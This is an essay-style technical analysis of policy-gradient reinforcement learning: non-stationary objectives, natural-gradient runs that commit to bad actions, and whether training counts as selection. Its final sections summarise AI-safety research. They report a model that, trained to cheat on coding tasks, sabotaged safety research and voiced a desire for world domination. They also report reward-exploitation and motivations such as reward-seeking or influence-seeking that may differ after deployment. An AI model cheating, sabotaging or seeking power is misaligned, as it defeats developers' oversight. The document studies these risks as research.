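The number-naming agent from the beginning has a true reward of −(a − 3)², and J peaks at θ = 3. Suppose the agent never sees this reward and learns instead from a straight-line model of it, with slope w. Fitted to the agent's answers at θ = 0, the line has a slope of 6. If the model were never refitted, the agent would keep raising θ forever. At θ = 4, the expected update is +6 with the old model but −2 with a newly fitted one. The objective is therefore a fixed function only if w and the line's intercept are included as arguments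 along with θ.

If the developer refits the line completely at every step, its slope is −2(θ − 3), which is the true slope of J. The reward model predicts the wrong reward for most numbers, but its errors are uncorrelated with a − θ, the policy's log-derivative, so they cancel as a compatible critic's errors do. The usual update is then correct without adding anything about the past. This is not guaranteed for a reward model with unsuitable features.

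Refitting usually lags behind the policy. Suppose θ changes at the rate w, and w moves towards its newly fitted value at a rate equal to the gap between them. An agent that starts at θ = 0 with w = 6 overshoots to about 5, then settles at 3 after smaller and smaller swings. This joint update isn't a gradient, because its cross-derivatives, 1 and −2, are unequal. If the developer instead refits the reward model to all the answers collected so far, the variables must include the whole dataset as well as θ.

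Some programs encourage exploration by adding a bonus for rarely tried actions or rarely visited states, which fades as those actions or states become familiar. Letcher and colleagues list intrinsic curiosity, a family of such methods, among those that don't optimize a single objective. Balduzzi and colleagues make a similar point about novelty search, whose target changes constantly.

In the two-action task, suppose an action that the agent has tried n times earns a bonus of 2/√n. An agent that has tried the good action 100 times and the bad action once gets bonuses of 0.2 and 2, so its expected update is

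p(1 − p)(1 + 0.2 − 2) = −0.8p(1 − p).

With the counts reversed, the update is +2.8p(1 − p), so two agents with the same θ move in opposite directions. The expected reward is a fixed function of θ and the two counts, and the usual update follows its slope with respect to θ. But the joint update fails the symmetry test, because a larger θ makes the good action's count grow faster, while a larger count reduces the update to θ. The update also leaves out how collecting a bonus now reduces later bonuses. As both counts grow, the bonuses fade and the update approaches the slope of J.

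If the program clears its counts at the start of every episode, the bonus is part of an ordinary task. J is then a fixed function of θ alone, and REINFORCE follows its gradient.

The learner also follows the gradient of a fixed function of θ if the bonus depends on how often the *current* policy visits each state. Let d(s) be the share of time that the policy spends in state s, and let the bonus be 1/√d(s). A learner that treats the bonuses as given follows the sum of ∇d(s)/√d(s) over all states, which is the gradient of 2Σ√d(s). This function is twice the average bonus, so its gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the average bonus. Any other bonus that depends only on a state's own share also gives the gradient of some fixed function. Real programs count visits over the whole of training, so their counts mix the shares of many earlier policies.

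**Worlds without resets.** If a robot starts each day where it stopped the night before, its expected return is a fixed function of the policy parameters θ and the world's starting state s together, but not of θ alone. If the long-run average reward doesn't depend on the starting state, we can use that as the objective instead, and the policy gradient theorem still gives its gradient.

A program that cuts the robot's life into days and treats each day as an episode computes a different update. The update accounts for how today's actions affect today's return, but not for how they affect where the robot starts tomorrow. Cutting the endless two-state task into one-step pieces gives an expected update of (0, 0.083) at θ = (0, 0), where the true gradient is (0.056, 0.083). The agent never learns to go to state 2, because the reward for going there always arrives in the next piece. Longer pieces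 recover more of the missing part of the gradient.

A population of people rarely resets either. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that traffic may settle within hours of a change in route recommendations, whereas loan applicants may take years to adapt to a new model. In the approach they describe, the next data distribution depends on both the deployed model and the current distribution. We can get a fixed function either by making the current distribution an input alongside θ, or by judging each model by its error after people have fully adapted. The second option works only if the population settles into the same state wherever it started.

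The two options can favour different models. In the loan example with μ = ε = 0.2, suppose people initially behave as if θ were 0 and close a tenth of the remaining gap after each step. The model with the lowest long-run error, θ = 0.333, starts with an error of 0.228, while the model that best fits the initial data, θ = 0.2, starts at 0.210. If the lender keeps whichever model it starts with, θ = 0.333 has the lower error only from the eleventh step onwards. A lender that retrains on current data never sees this benefit. For reinforcement learning in environments that adjust gradually, Rank and colleagues combine samples from several deployments, which helps most when the environment depends strongly on its own past. Their method also aims for a stable policy, however.

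Waiting doesn't undo a permanent change. If a robot has jammed its only door, the objective depends on the door's condition as well as on θ.

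## Natural gradient on a bandit, where sampled runs can settle on the wrong action

In the two-action task, no opponent adapts and no door can jam, so J(θ) = p is a fixed function of θ. An agent that follows the exact natural gradient, a rescaled version of ∇J, reaches the best policy from any starting point. If the agent instead estimates the natural gradient from its own samples, the estimate is correct on average at every θ, but some runs still settle on the action that gives no reward.

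### Rescaling the gradient

The plain gradient measures a step by its length in θ, but steps of the same length can change the policy's behaviour by different amounts. Raising θ from 0 to 1 raises p from 0.5 to 0.73, while raising θ from −10 to −9 raises p from 0.00005 to 0.00012. The natural gradient measures a step by how much it changes the action probabilities. It is calculated by multiplying ∇J by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. Each entry of that matrix is the product of two log-derivatives, averaged over actions drawn from the policy.

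With one parameter, the matrix is a single number, the average squared log-derivative. In the two-action task, this average is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p). The slope of J is also p(1 − p), so the natural gradient is 1 at every θ. The plateau disappears, and the climb from p = 0.01 to p = 0.5 takes 4.6 units of time instead of 108.

For a softmax policy with several actions, the slope of J with respect to the logit of action a is π(a)(r(a) − r̄), where r̄ is the policy's average reward. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) points out that this gradient equals the Fisher matrix times the list of rewards. Multiplying by the inverse therefore leaves only the rewards. (Strictly, the matrix has no inverse, because adding the same number to every logit changes nothing. For the same reason, it doesn't matter which solution we pick.) With step size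 η, the exact update adds ηr(a) to the logit of each action. Softmax probabilities are proportional to e raised to the logit, so

new π(a) = π(a)e^(ηr(a)) / Σ_b π(b)e^(ηr(b)).

Each step multiplies every action's probability by e^(ηr(a)) and then rescales the results to sum to 1. On the task with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, the plain gradient needed more than 7,000 steps. From the same starting point with η = 0.4, each natural-gradient step raises the ratio of the best action's probability to the second-best's by about 4%. The best action overtakes the second-best after 40 steps and has a probability of 99.8% after 200. In tasks with several steps, Lee and Ryu give the same formula for each state, with action values in place of rewards.

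The formula also describes a population of competing types, if π(a) is the share of type a and e^(ηr(a)) is its growth per generation. For small steps it becomes the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory,

dπ(a)/dt = π(a)(r(a) − r̄),

in which the types that do better than average spread. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, set out the link to policy gradients. They show that the multiplicative update is the same as the standard discrete-time replicator equation and as Hedge, an algorithm that weights each action by e raised to its accumulated reward. They call the relationship between Hedge and the replicator equation well known, and cite sources going back to 1999. They also prove that a neural network can apply the natural gradient to its softmax output alone and use the plain gradient for the layers below.

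The plain gradient multiplies each logit's change by one more factor of π(a) than the natural gradient does, so an action that has become rare recovers slowly. Hennes and colleagues showed this in repeated matching pennies, against an opponent who played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. They measured regret, the reward lost compared with the best single action in hindsight. After they added a third action that always lost, the plain gradient's regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds, while Hedge's stayed constant. Both learners saw the reward of every action in every round, so neither relied on samples.

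In the bandit tasks here, the expected natural-gradient update is the gradient of a fixed function. With one parameter per action, the update is the constant vector of rewards, which is the gradient of Σ r(a)θ(a). With a single parameter θ, the update is 1, which is the derivative of θ. Following either update exactly also raises J to its upper limit.

### A hundred sampled runs

An agent that sees only the reward of the action it picks can divide its REINFORCE estimate by p(1 − p). With baseline b, this gives (1 − b)/p after the good action and b/(1 − p) after the bad one. The average is (1 − b) + b = 1 for every b, so the estimate is unbiased.

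Chung and colleagues tested this learner with b = −1, which makes the two estimates 2/p and −1/(1 − p). They did 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The learner settled on the worse action in 5% of runs at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest.

With this baseline, whichever action the agent picks becomes more likely. (Adding 1 to both rewards would have the same effect.) Take a step size of 1 and start at p = 0.5. If the agent picks the bad action, θ falls by 2 and p drops to 0.12. The agent will now probably pick the bad action again, which lowers p to 0.04, and a third time lowers it to 0.015. Each further bad pick lowers θ by at least 1, so p shrinks at least exponentially. The probability that the agent never tries the good action is

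0.5 × 0.88 × 0.96 × 0.985 × ⋯ ≈ 0.41.

The factors approach 1 so quickly that their infinite product stays above zero. Halving the step size lowers the product to 0.24. Chung and colleagues prove that the product is positive for every negative baseline and every constant step size.

The agent can settle on the bad action even if it picks the good one first. That first pick raises θ to 4 and p to 0.982. If the agent then picks the bad action, which has a probability of 0.018, dividing by 1 − p makes θ fall by about 56. From then on, the agent is practically certain to pick the bad action.

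### The average update and the average run

At any one θ, the average update equals the exact natural gradient. The average θ over all possible runs therefore rises by exactly one step size per update, just as it does for the exact learner. The average policy does not keep pace. With a step size of 1 and a start at p = 0.5, the figures are:

| Updates | Average θ over sampled runs | p with exact updates | Average p over sampled runs |
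|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Limit | ∞ | 1 | about 0.58 |

After one update, half of the runs are at θ = 4 and half are at θ = −2. Their average θ is 1, which would give p = 0.73, but their average p is (0.98 + 0.12)/2 = 0.55. The two halves then collect different data. Runs at θ = −2 pick the bad action 88% of the time, and in most of them θ falls further. The expected update F(θ) averages over the samples that an agent could draw at one θ, but after a single update the runs no longer share the same θ.

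Chung and colleagues describe the result as convergence to the optimal policy in expectation but not with probability 1. The expected parameter goes to infinity, where the policy is optimal, but the average reward levels off below its maximum. They conclude that treating reinforcement learning as optimizing a black-box function J(θ) may not be enough, because the current parameters affect the data used in every later update.

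The usual convergence guarantees for noisy gradient methods don't apply here, because they require the noise to have bounded variance. The variance of this estimate is (1 − p − b)²/(p(1 − p)), which is unbounded. With b = −1, it is 9 at p = 0.5 and 400 at p = 0.01. But large variance alone doesn't explain the failures, because learners with equally noisy estimates can behave quite differently.

### Baselines with equal variance

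In the two-action task, the baseline with the least variance is 1 − p. It makes both estimates equal to 1, so every run follows the exact path. Adding ε to this baseline gives the same variance as subtracting ε. At p = 0.5, adding and subtracting 1.5 gives:

| Baseline | Estimate after the good action | Estimate after the bad action | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +4 | −2 | 1 | 3 |
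| 2 | −2 | +4 | 1 | 3 |

The low baseline makes the agent more likely to repeat the action it has just taken, and the high one makes it less likely to. Chung and colleagues call these behaviours committal and non-committal. They prove that runs can settle on the bad action if ε is below −1. If ε is between −1 and 1, the probability that the policy is close to optimal approaches 1. If ε is 1 or more, θ eventually exceeds any given level, but it may fall back again.

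With three actions, the agent can settle on the wrong one even with the minimum-variance baseline. Suppose the rewards are 1, 0.7 and 0 and the agent starts with equal probabilities. The baseline is then about 0.57, below the second action's reward, so picking that action makes it more likely. The baseline then falls towards 0.5, because it gives less weight to the reward of an action that dominates the policy. So the second action becomes more likely each time the agent picks it, and with positive probability the agent never picks anything else.

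A constant baseline between 0.7 and 1 prevents this. Sampling the best action raises its probability, and sampling either of the other two lowers the probability of the one sampled, so every sample makes the best action more likely. Chung and colleagues prove that the agent reaches the best policy with probability 1, although the variance is higher than with the minimum-variance baseline. But choosing such a baseline requires knowing roughly what rewards the best two actions give.

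They also tried the three-action task from a bad start, with probabilities of about 0.6%, 12% and 88%, and plotted 15 runs for each baseline. Some runs settled on the second action with the minimum-variance baseline and with a baseline 0.5 below it. With a baseline 0.5 above it, every run reached the best action. The policy's current average reward, a more practical baseline, also led to the best action, but slowly.

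Similar differences appeared in a 10 × 10 grid of four rooms, where the best of three goals was in the farthest room. With a baseline 1 below the minimum-variance value, the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. Agents with higher baselines earned more, but their policies remained too random to be optimal. Chung and colleagues used exact action values in this experiment, so a poor critic can't explain the result. Their proofs cover only one-step tasks.

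### How fast an algorithm commits

The plain gradient avoids the trap because its steps shrink as the policy becomes more certain. With b = −1 and a step size of 1, picking the bad action lowers θ by only p. After 100 bad picks in a row from p = 0.5, p is still about 0.01. In general, p falls like 1/t after t bad picks. The chance of never trying the good action is a product of factors like 1 − 1/t, and this product shrinks to zero, so the agent eventually tries the good action.

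In their 2021 paper on stochasticity, Mei and colleagues generalize this comparison with a measure called the committal rate. If an agent picks the same action forever, the committal rate is the largest exponent κ for which the combined probability of all the other actions falls at least as fast as 1/t^κ. It is 1 for the plain softmax gradient and infinite for the sampled natural gradient, because the decline there is exponential.

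Mei and colleagues prove that an algorithm can reach the best policy with probability 1 only if its committal rate κ is at most 1 for every worse action. If κ is above 1 for some worse action, the infinite product stays positive, so the agent may keep picking that action forever. But a low rate isn't enough. An algorithm that never changes θ has a committal rate of 0 and learns nothing, and a natural gradient with a baseline above the best reward never settles on an action.

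They compare three methods, assuming positive rewards and a single best action:

| Method | Shortfall from the best reward with exact gradients | Outcome with sampled gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax gradient | Proportional to 1/t | Approaches the best policy |
| Natural gradient | Shrinks exponentially | Can settle on any action |
| Normalized gradient | Shrinks exponentially | Can settle on any action |

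The normalized gradient divides ∇J by its length. Its sampled version is biased because it divides one random quantity by another, and its expected update may also point the wrong way. The sampled natural gradient doesn't have this bias, so its failures come from sampling alone. Averaging a fixed number of samples in each update doesn't remove the risk of settling on the wrong action.

The table reflects a trade-off that Mei and colleagues prove for a broad class of algorithms. To approach the best policy faster than 1/t, an algorithm needs a committal rate above 1 for the best action. If it has no way to distinguish that action from the others, it will commit just as fast to some worse one and may get stuck there. Such an algorithm can't both reach the best policy with probability 1 and have a chance of converging to a single action faster than 1/t. The theorem assumes that the committal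 rate for the best action equals the rate for at least one other, and that no sequence of picks makes the best action more likely than picking it every time. The baseline between the two highest rewards avoids the trade-off because it makes the committal rate infinite for the best action and zero for the rest.

These proofs assume that each action gives the same reward every time, which Mei and colleagues call a significant limitation. The assumption makes the failures more striking, since trying an action once is enough to learn its reward. Because of it, the positive results also need separate proofs for noisy rewards.

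Mei and colleagues suggest that the trade-off explains why practitioners often have to run TRPO and PPO with several random seeds, because both algorithms build on the natural gradient. This is plausible, but the theorem doesn't cover PPO's clipping or neural networks.

### Remedies

An agent can use the natural gradient and avoid settling on the wrong action by sampling its actions from a separate behaviour policy. Chung and colleagues do this and correct the updates with importance weights. If the behaviour policy gives every action a probability of at least ε_t at step t, the trained policy approaches the best one for any bounded baseline, provided that tε_t² grows without limit. The minimum probability may therefore shrink over time, but more slowly than 1/√t. Picking at random 10% of the time, as in the earlier two-action example, keeps the minimum at 0.05, but the agent then continues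 to pick the bad action during training.

The proof of this result allows noisy rewards. The extra sampling increases the variance over much of the range of policies and reduces it near the extremes, where agents get stuck.

Another option is to shrink the steps over time. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) cites a 2022 proof that the sampled natural gradient converges if its baseline is the policy's average reward and its step size falls like 1/t. The shortfall then also falls like 1/t, rather than exponentially.

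Mei and colleagues suggest accepting the risk and running several learners at once. If each run fails independently with probability 0.22, five runs all fail about once in 2,000 attempts. Otherwise, the best run still converges exponentially fast, though five runs need five times as much data as one.

### The plain gradient with noisy rewards

Later research has concentrated on the plain softmax gradient, which is slower but does not get stuck on a wrong action. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* proves that it reaches the best policy under noisy rewards if the constant step size is small enough. A follow-up, *Small steps no more* (2025), proves that the policy converges to the best action with probability 1 for any constant step size, provided that rewards are bounded and no two actions have the same average reward.

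The proof first shows that the agent must keep picking at least two actions, because the update to the chosen action's logit contains the factor 1 − π(a). Over time, the average reward settles above the reward of the worst of these actions, so that action's logit falls without limit. The proof then eliminates the next-worst action in the same way, until only the best is left.

A guarantee of convergence with probability 1 doesn't limit how long convergence takes. In the same paper's simulations, four actions had average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, and each step size was tested in ten runs of a million steps. With step sizes of 1 and 10, every run came very close to the best policy. With a step size of 100, one run was still far from it at the end, and with 1,000, three were. These runs were stuck near worse actions, where J is almost flat. One run at step size 100 recovered after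 a long period with hardly any progress. The earlier theory would have required a step size below 0.00007, which is far smaller than this task needed.

*Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the result for any constant step size to policies whose logits are linear in a set of features, under conditions on the features and rewards.

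The step size affects regret, the reward the agent loses along the way. With two actions whose average rewards differ by Δ, a step size below Δ keeps regret proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps, while a larger one can fail to. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) attributes the proof to Baudry and colleagues (2025).

With more actions, the step size may have to be far smaller. Lattimore analyses a continuous-time approximation in which two actions are nearly equally good and many others are much worse. At first the two good actions both gain probability at the expense of the rest, but noise makes one of them gain faster. The agent then picks that action more often, which increases its lead. By the time the bad actions have become negligible, one of the two good actions has nearly all the probability, and it may be the slightly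 worse one. The agent then faces a two-action problem from a very bad starting point. The exact gradient, starting from equal probabilities, would have kept the best action the most probable throughout.

In this example, the regret grows in proportion to the number of steps unless the step size is on the order of Δ². For a gap of 0.01, that means a step size of around 0.0001 instead of 0.01. The result is consistent with convergence with probability 1, because the number of actions in the example has to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a fixed number of actions, the agent still recovers eventually, but the time it takes can grow exponentially with the number of actions.

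Lattimore also proves that small enough steps avoid the problem. For a run of n steps, the step size must be at most Δ²/(8 log(2n²)), and the regret is then at most a constant times k log(k) log(n) divided by the step size, where k is the number of actions. With ten actions, a gap of 0.1 and a million steps, the step size must be at most about 0.00004. The bound then exceeds the total reward at stake, so it is informative only for much longer runs. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) extends the argument to ordinary discrete updates. It also reports that Baudry and colleagues found a small flaw in an earlier proof of logarithmic regret, and that the corrected argument probably gives a bound that is a power of the logarithm instead.

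*Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) relaxes Lattimore's conditions on the step size and covers continuous and discrete time. Its threshold for logarithmic regret shrinks in proportion to 1/k, which agrees with a conjecture by Baudry and colleagues.

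## What the cases say about training as selection

In the natural-gradient example, J was fixed and the expected update increased it, yet some runs settled on the worse action. So training can be called "selection" in several senses, and a fixed J supports only some of them. Demski's *Selection vs Control* gives selection four features: every option is freely accessible, feedback is direct, an option's quality doesn't depend on earlier choices, and only the final output matters. These features form a loose cluster, so a process can have just some of them.

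### Demski's features, with settings of θ as the options

If J is fixed, the quality of a parameter setting doesn't depend on the search's earlier choices. Demski briefly mentions that an objective could depend on those choices, but treats this as a strange case of little interest to the essay. Such objectives are ordinary in reinforcement learning, for example those with novelty bonuses or refitted reward models.

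Even when J is fixed, the learner can't try arbitrary parameter settings at any time, because a run follows a single path through them. Demski replies that local search still counts as selection. On this view, the part of the search that decides where to look next is a controller inside a selection process, because each evaluation uses computing time that the search can't get back.

That reply works well for supervised learning, where the dataset contains the right answers whatever θ is. In on-policy training, θ also determines what the learner can find out. The sampled natural-gradient learner sometimes never tried the good action. In such a run, the good policy keeps its value, but the learner won't find it. A developer can still restore an earlier copy of the parameters or start again. PEGASUS is closer to an ordinary search, because it can test any policy on its stored scenarios at any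 time.

Feedback on each setting is also fairly indirect. Demski accepts noisy feedback and counts stochastic gradient descent as selection, but a policy-gradient learner usually doesn't evaluate the settings it might move to. It scores actions taken at the current θ, calculates a direction and moves, without checking that J is higher at the new setting. To check whether J had risen from 0.50 to 0.51 in the two-action task, the learner would need about 5,000 episodes at each setting just to bring the standard error of the difference down to 0.01.

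Whether only the final output matters depends on how people use the algorithm. Demski classes bandits as control, even though the quality of each option doesn't change over time, because the agent receives the reward from every choice. It has to weigh trying an uncertain option against using the best one so far. In the two-action task, the noise-free climb from p = 0.01 to p = 0.5 takes about 1,080 updates with a step size of 0.1. If the agent makes one choice per update, it earns about 56 rewards on the way and misses more than 1,000. The missed rewards don't matter to a developer who trains in a simulator and keeps only the last policy, but they would matter to a clinic choosing treatments. Demski observes that researchers developed reinforcement learning for problems like the clinic's but often use it as the developer does.

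Natural selection fits the criteria on this list poorly. A commenter on Demski's essay points out that it can make only local modifications, that earlier organisms form part of the environment in which later ones compete, and that it has no final output. By these criteria, on-policy training with a fixed J is a better example of selection than evolution is. Demski calls evolution an obvious case of selection but concedes that it resembles an online algorithm, where every outcome counts. He ends by suggesting that selection and control may be two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of process. That seems right for on-policy training, which can be analyzed as selection when a developer compares finished runs and as control within each run, where earlier steps help determine the path that later ones follow.

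### Settings and habits

People also speak of selection *within* a policy, where actions or habits become more probable when they lead to reward. This is a different claim, because the selection is among actions or habits rather than settings of θ.

Levins and Lewontin (1983), in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, distinguish two ways a collection can change. In transformational change, every member changes, as when a universe of stars ages because each star does. In variational change, the members stay the same and their proportions shift, which is how Darwin explained evolution. A network's parameters change transformationally, since there is only one θ and it moves, while the actions within a policy change variationally. In the two-action task, the good action remains the same action as its share p grows from 0.1 to 0.9.

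The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, puts numbers on the two kinds of change. Suppose each type in a population has a value z, and let w be the factor by which its share grows. Then

change in average z = Cov(w, z) + average of w × (change in z).

The covariance measures the effect of changing shares, and the other term measures changes in the members themselves. Suppose we treat the actions in the two-action task as the types and their rewards as the values. If p rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the good action's share doubles, so its w is 2 and the covariance is 0.1 × 2 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.1, which is the whole improvement in J. If we instead treat θ as the only member of a population, the covariance is zero and all the change is in the other term.

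In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, Frank (2025) derives one formula that covers both natural selection and gradient methods. Frank starts with a population of parameter vectors and lets the vectors draw together around their average, so that the slope of fitness against the parameters becomes an ordinary gradient. The population's covariance matrix vanishes in the process, and another measure of the geometry, such as the inverse of the curvature, replaces it. Frank calls the general formula "simply a notational partition of change". The formula is useful for comparing algorithms, but it doesn't show that gradient ascent on a single θ involves a population.

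A fixed J gives each parameter setting a fixed value, but the value of a single habit still depends on the agent's other habits. In the two-state task with γ = 0.9, choosing a1 in state 1 is worth 0.45 if the agent picks a1 half the time in state 2, and 0.81 if it picks a1 there 90% of the time. Habits that share parameters also strengthen and weaken together, so a good habit can weaken because of a bad one.

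### The behavioral selection model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on AI safety, uses selection among habits to predict what advanced AI systems will try to do. The units of selection are "cognitive patterns", computations inside a network that influence its actions. For example, a robot might have a circuit that makes it more likely to grab trash when it sees some. If grabbing trash earns reward, reinforcement learning strengthens that circuit. The essay therefore predicts that AI systems will tend to have patterns that gain influence through the behaviour they cause.

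To apply the model, we draw a graph of causes that runs from the AI's actions, through things like passing tests and earning reward, to a pattern's influence in the finished system. We then ask how much the actions that a pattern favours would increase its influence. In the essay's simplest graph, three kinds of motivation do as well as possible:

- wanting reward, or something closely tied to it;
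- wanting some distant outcome, for which staying influential is a means;
- a patchwork of narrower drives that together earn the maximum reward.

All three can produce the same behaviour in training, so they can have exactly the same J. The author later clarified that the distinction matters because systems that are indistinguishable in training may act very differently after deployment. J depends on θ only through behaviour in the training task, so we can't infer which motivation a system has from knowing that J is fixed, or even that training has maximized it. To predict the motivation, the essay adds what it calls an implicit prior, which includes the habits a language model learned from text before reinforcement learning and a possible tendency towards simpler motivations. An AI's behaviour may also influence its own training, which makes its motivation harder to predict.

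The basic model assumes an idealized policy-gradient method in which reward alone determines influence. The essay then allows for developers who test a model and retrain it if they dislike the results. It also covers path dependence. If training penalizes an AI for a crude trick early on, the AI may never try a subtler version that would have earned more reward. The final motivations then depend on a long chain of earlier updates, which a graph of one typical episode can't show. The later clarification adds that the model leaves out something broader, the AI's own reflection and deliberation, which might turn out to be the main cause of its motivations.

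Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses "selection" in yet another way in *The persona selection model*. It proposes that a language model first learns to imitate many kinds of character, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant, roughly within the range the model has already learned. In one experiment, training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. When the researchers explicitly asked for the cheating during training, these broader changes didn't appear. The cheating was the same in both cases, so rewarding it doesn't by itself determine which other habits the model picks up.

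### Whether gradient training has a pool of candidates

*Optimisation*, an essay on the difference between selective and predictive processes, lists gradient descent on Atari games as an example of selection. One reader objected that gradient descent has no pool of candidates, no acceptance or rejection and no real competition. Another replied that gradient descent selects among all the small steps it could take, using the local slope to compare them.

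The reply stretches the word "selection", because the learner never tries the steps it supposedly rejects. It uses calculus to find the best direction instead. So the objection seems correct for settings of θ, but it is much weaker for actions. GRPO and rejection sampling both have a pool of competing answers, and rejection sampling even discards the wrong ones, though all the answers come from a single model.

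Evolution strategies do use a pool of parameter settings. They add random noise to a model's weights to create many variants, score each variant, and move the weights towards the variants that scored well. According to *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), reinforcement learning can search only by changing the probabilities of actions, whereas evolution strategies search the parameter space directly. *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2026) combines the two methods. Each variant writes one answer, and the main model then learns to write the better answers rather than moving towards the better variants.

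The reader who objected cited *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) as evidence that evolution strategies and reinforcement learning behave differently. In that paper, the researchers used evolution strategies to train models with billions of parameters, using only 30 variants at a time. It reports that this method consistently kept the models' behaviour reasonable, while reinforcement learning tended to exploit flaws in the reward unless the researchers added a penalty.

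Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, compared evolution strategies with GRPO on a model of 4 billion parameters. When they trained a fresh copy on each task, the two methods had similar accuracy:

| Task | Before training | Evolution strategies, 100 rounds | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic puzzles | 20.5% | 75.1% | 74.5% |
| Mathematics | 61.8% | 72.4% | 68.8% |
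| Chemistry | 63.4% | 68.1% | 74.9% |
| Reading comprehension | 83.7% | 87.2% | 86.6% |

They also trained one model on all four tasks in turn. By the end, evolution strategies had moved the weights 94 times as far as GRPO had, in a direction almost perpendicular to GRPO's. Most of that movement was a random walk that had little to do with the reward. Hoy and colleagues derive a formula for the walk's squared length, α²dT/N, where α is the learning rate, d the number of parameters, T the number of rounds and N the number of variants. With α = 0.00075, d of about 4 billion, T = 400 and N = 30, the predicted length is 173, and the measured length was 173.0.

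The random movement in evolution strategies lowered accuracy on a test of general knowledge from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO raised it to 78.3%. On the training tasks, models with parameters on the straight line between the two methods' final parameters did about as well as the endpoints, or better. So J can have a broad, high region in which different methods end up far apart, and a model's position in that region affects abilities that J doesn't measure. This supports the view that the mechanism matters even when two methods reach a similar J. It doesn't show that selection requires a pool of variants, and even in evolution strategies no variant survives, because the update averages over all of them.

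### Small mutations and the gradient

Random change and selection can follow a gradient even without a population. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analyse a process that tries random changes to all the parameters of a single network at once. It keeps any change that doesn't increase the loss, and keeps a change that increases the loss by ΔU with probability e^(−βΔU), where β sets how strict the test is. When the changes are very small, the parameters follow gradient descent plus random noise.

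In the number-naming task, if we take the loss to be −J, the slope of J at θ = 0 is 6. If each proposed change has a standard deviation of σ = 0.01 and β = 1, the average change per step, or drift, is ½βσ² × 6 = 0.0003, while the random part has a standard deviation of about 0.01. The random part grows with the square root of the number of steps, so the total drift takes about 1,100 steps to equal it. If the network instead rejects every change that increases the loss, the average step is about 0.004, whatever the size of the slope.

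The result holds only if the loss is a fixed function that the program can evaluate exactly, the parameters vary continuously, and the proposed changes are tiny, independent and equally likely in every direction. Whitelam and colleagues also say that more elaborate schemes, such as those with populations of interacting networks or changing architectures, don't correspond to simple gradient descent. Biological evolution fails to meet most of these conditions. Levins and Lewontin reject the idea that organisms solve fixed problems set by their environment, because organisms and environments shape each other. In this respect, policy-gradient training on a fixed J fits the mathematical model better than evolution does.

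The equivalence is also weaker than it sounds, because most local methods would pass the same test, whether or not we would call them selection. If a method uses only nearby values of a smooth function and treats all directions alike, then when its steps are tiny, only the gradient can determine their direction.

The noise in REINFORCE also differs from the noise in random mutation. In the two-state task at θ = (0, 0), every episode of REINFORCE without a baseline either raises both parameters by the same amount or leaves both unchanged. Random mutations would move the two parameters in opposite directions about half the time. A difference in noise alone can change where a run ends, as the comparison of baselines showed.

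Whitelam and colleagues describe the average over many runs as equivalent to gradient descent. This is correct for the next step when all the runs have the same θ. Once the runs have spread out, it is still correct in the number-naming task, where the slope is linear in θ, but not in the two-action task.

### What each claim requires

We can now match the different claims about selection to the three questions about a fixed function, the expected update and the sampled runs.

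| Claim | Fixed function of θ? | Expected update climbs it? | Sampled runs follow the expected path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each setting keeps its quality during training | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Training moves towards better settings | Required | Required | Required if the claim is about a single run |
| Training strengthens habits that earn reward | Not required | Not required, but updates must favour those habits | The habits must at least appear in the samples |
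| Small mutations with selection approximate gradient ascent | Required | Required, for small changes | Not required at a single θ |

An update can increase J without being the gradient of J, so training can move towards better settings even if the update fails the symmetry test. Whether it does depends on how far the update departs from the gradient, since leaving out γᵗ can lead to the worst policy.

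The behavioral selection model doesn't require the objective to be a fixed function of θ. In matching pennies, the habit of choosing heads grows whenever heads is earning reward, although neither player improves overall. But the model does assume that the update strengthens the behaviour that earns reward, and a fixed reward rule doesn't guarantee this, as GRPO's division by answer length showed. To predict which habits will spread, we have to look at the whole update, not only the reward.

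Training also can't select for a behaviour until the policy samples it, even if the behaviour would earn a high reward. The essay suggests that many current language models finish training without some of the reward-exploiting tricks that selection would favour, because they never sampled them.
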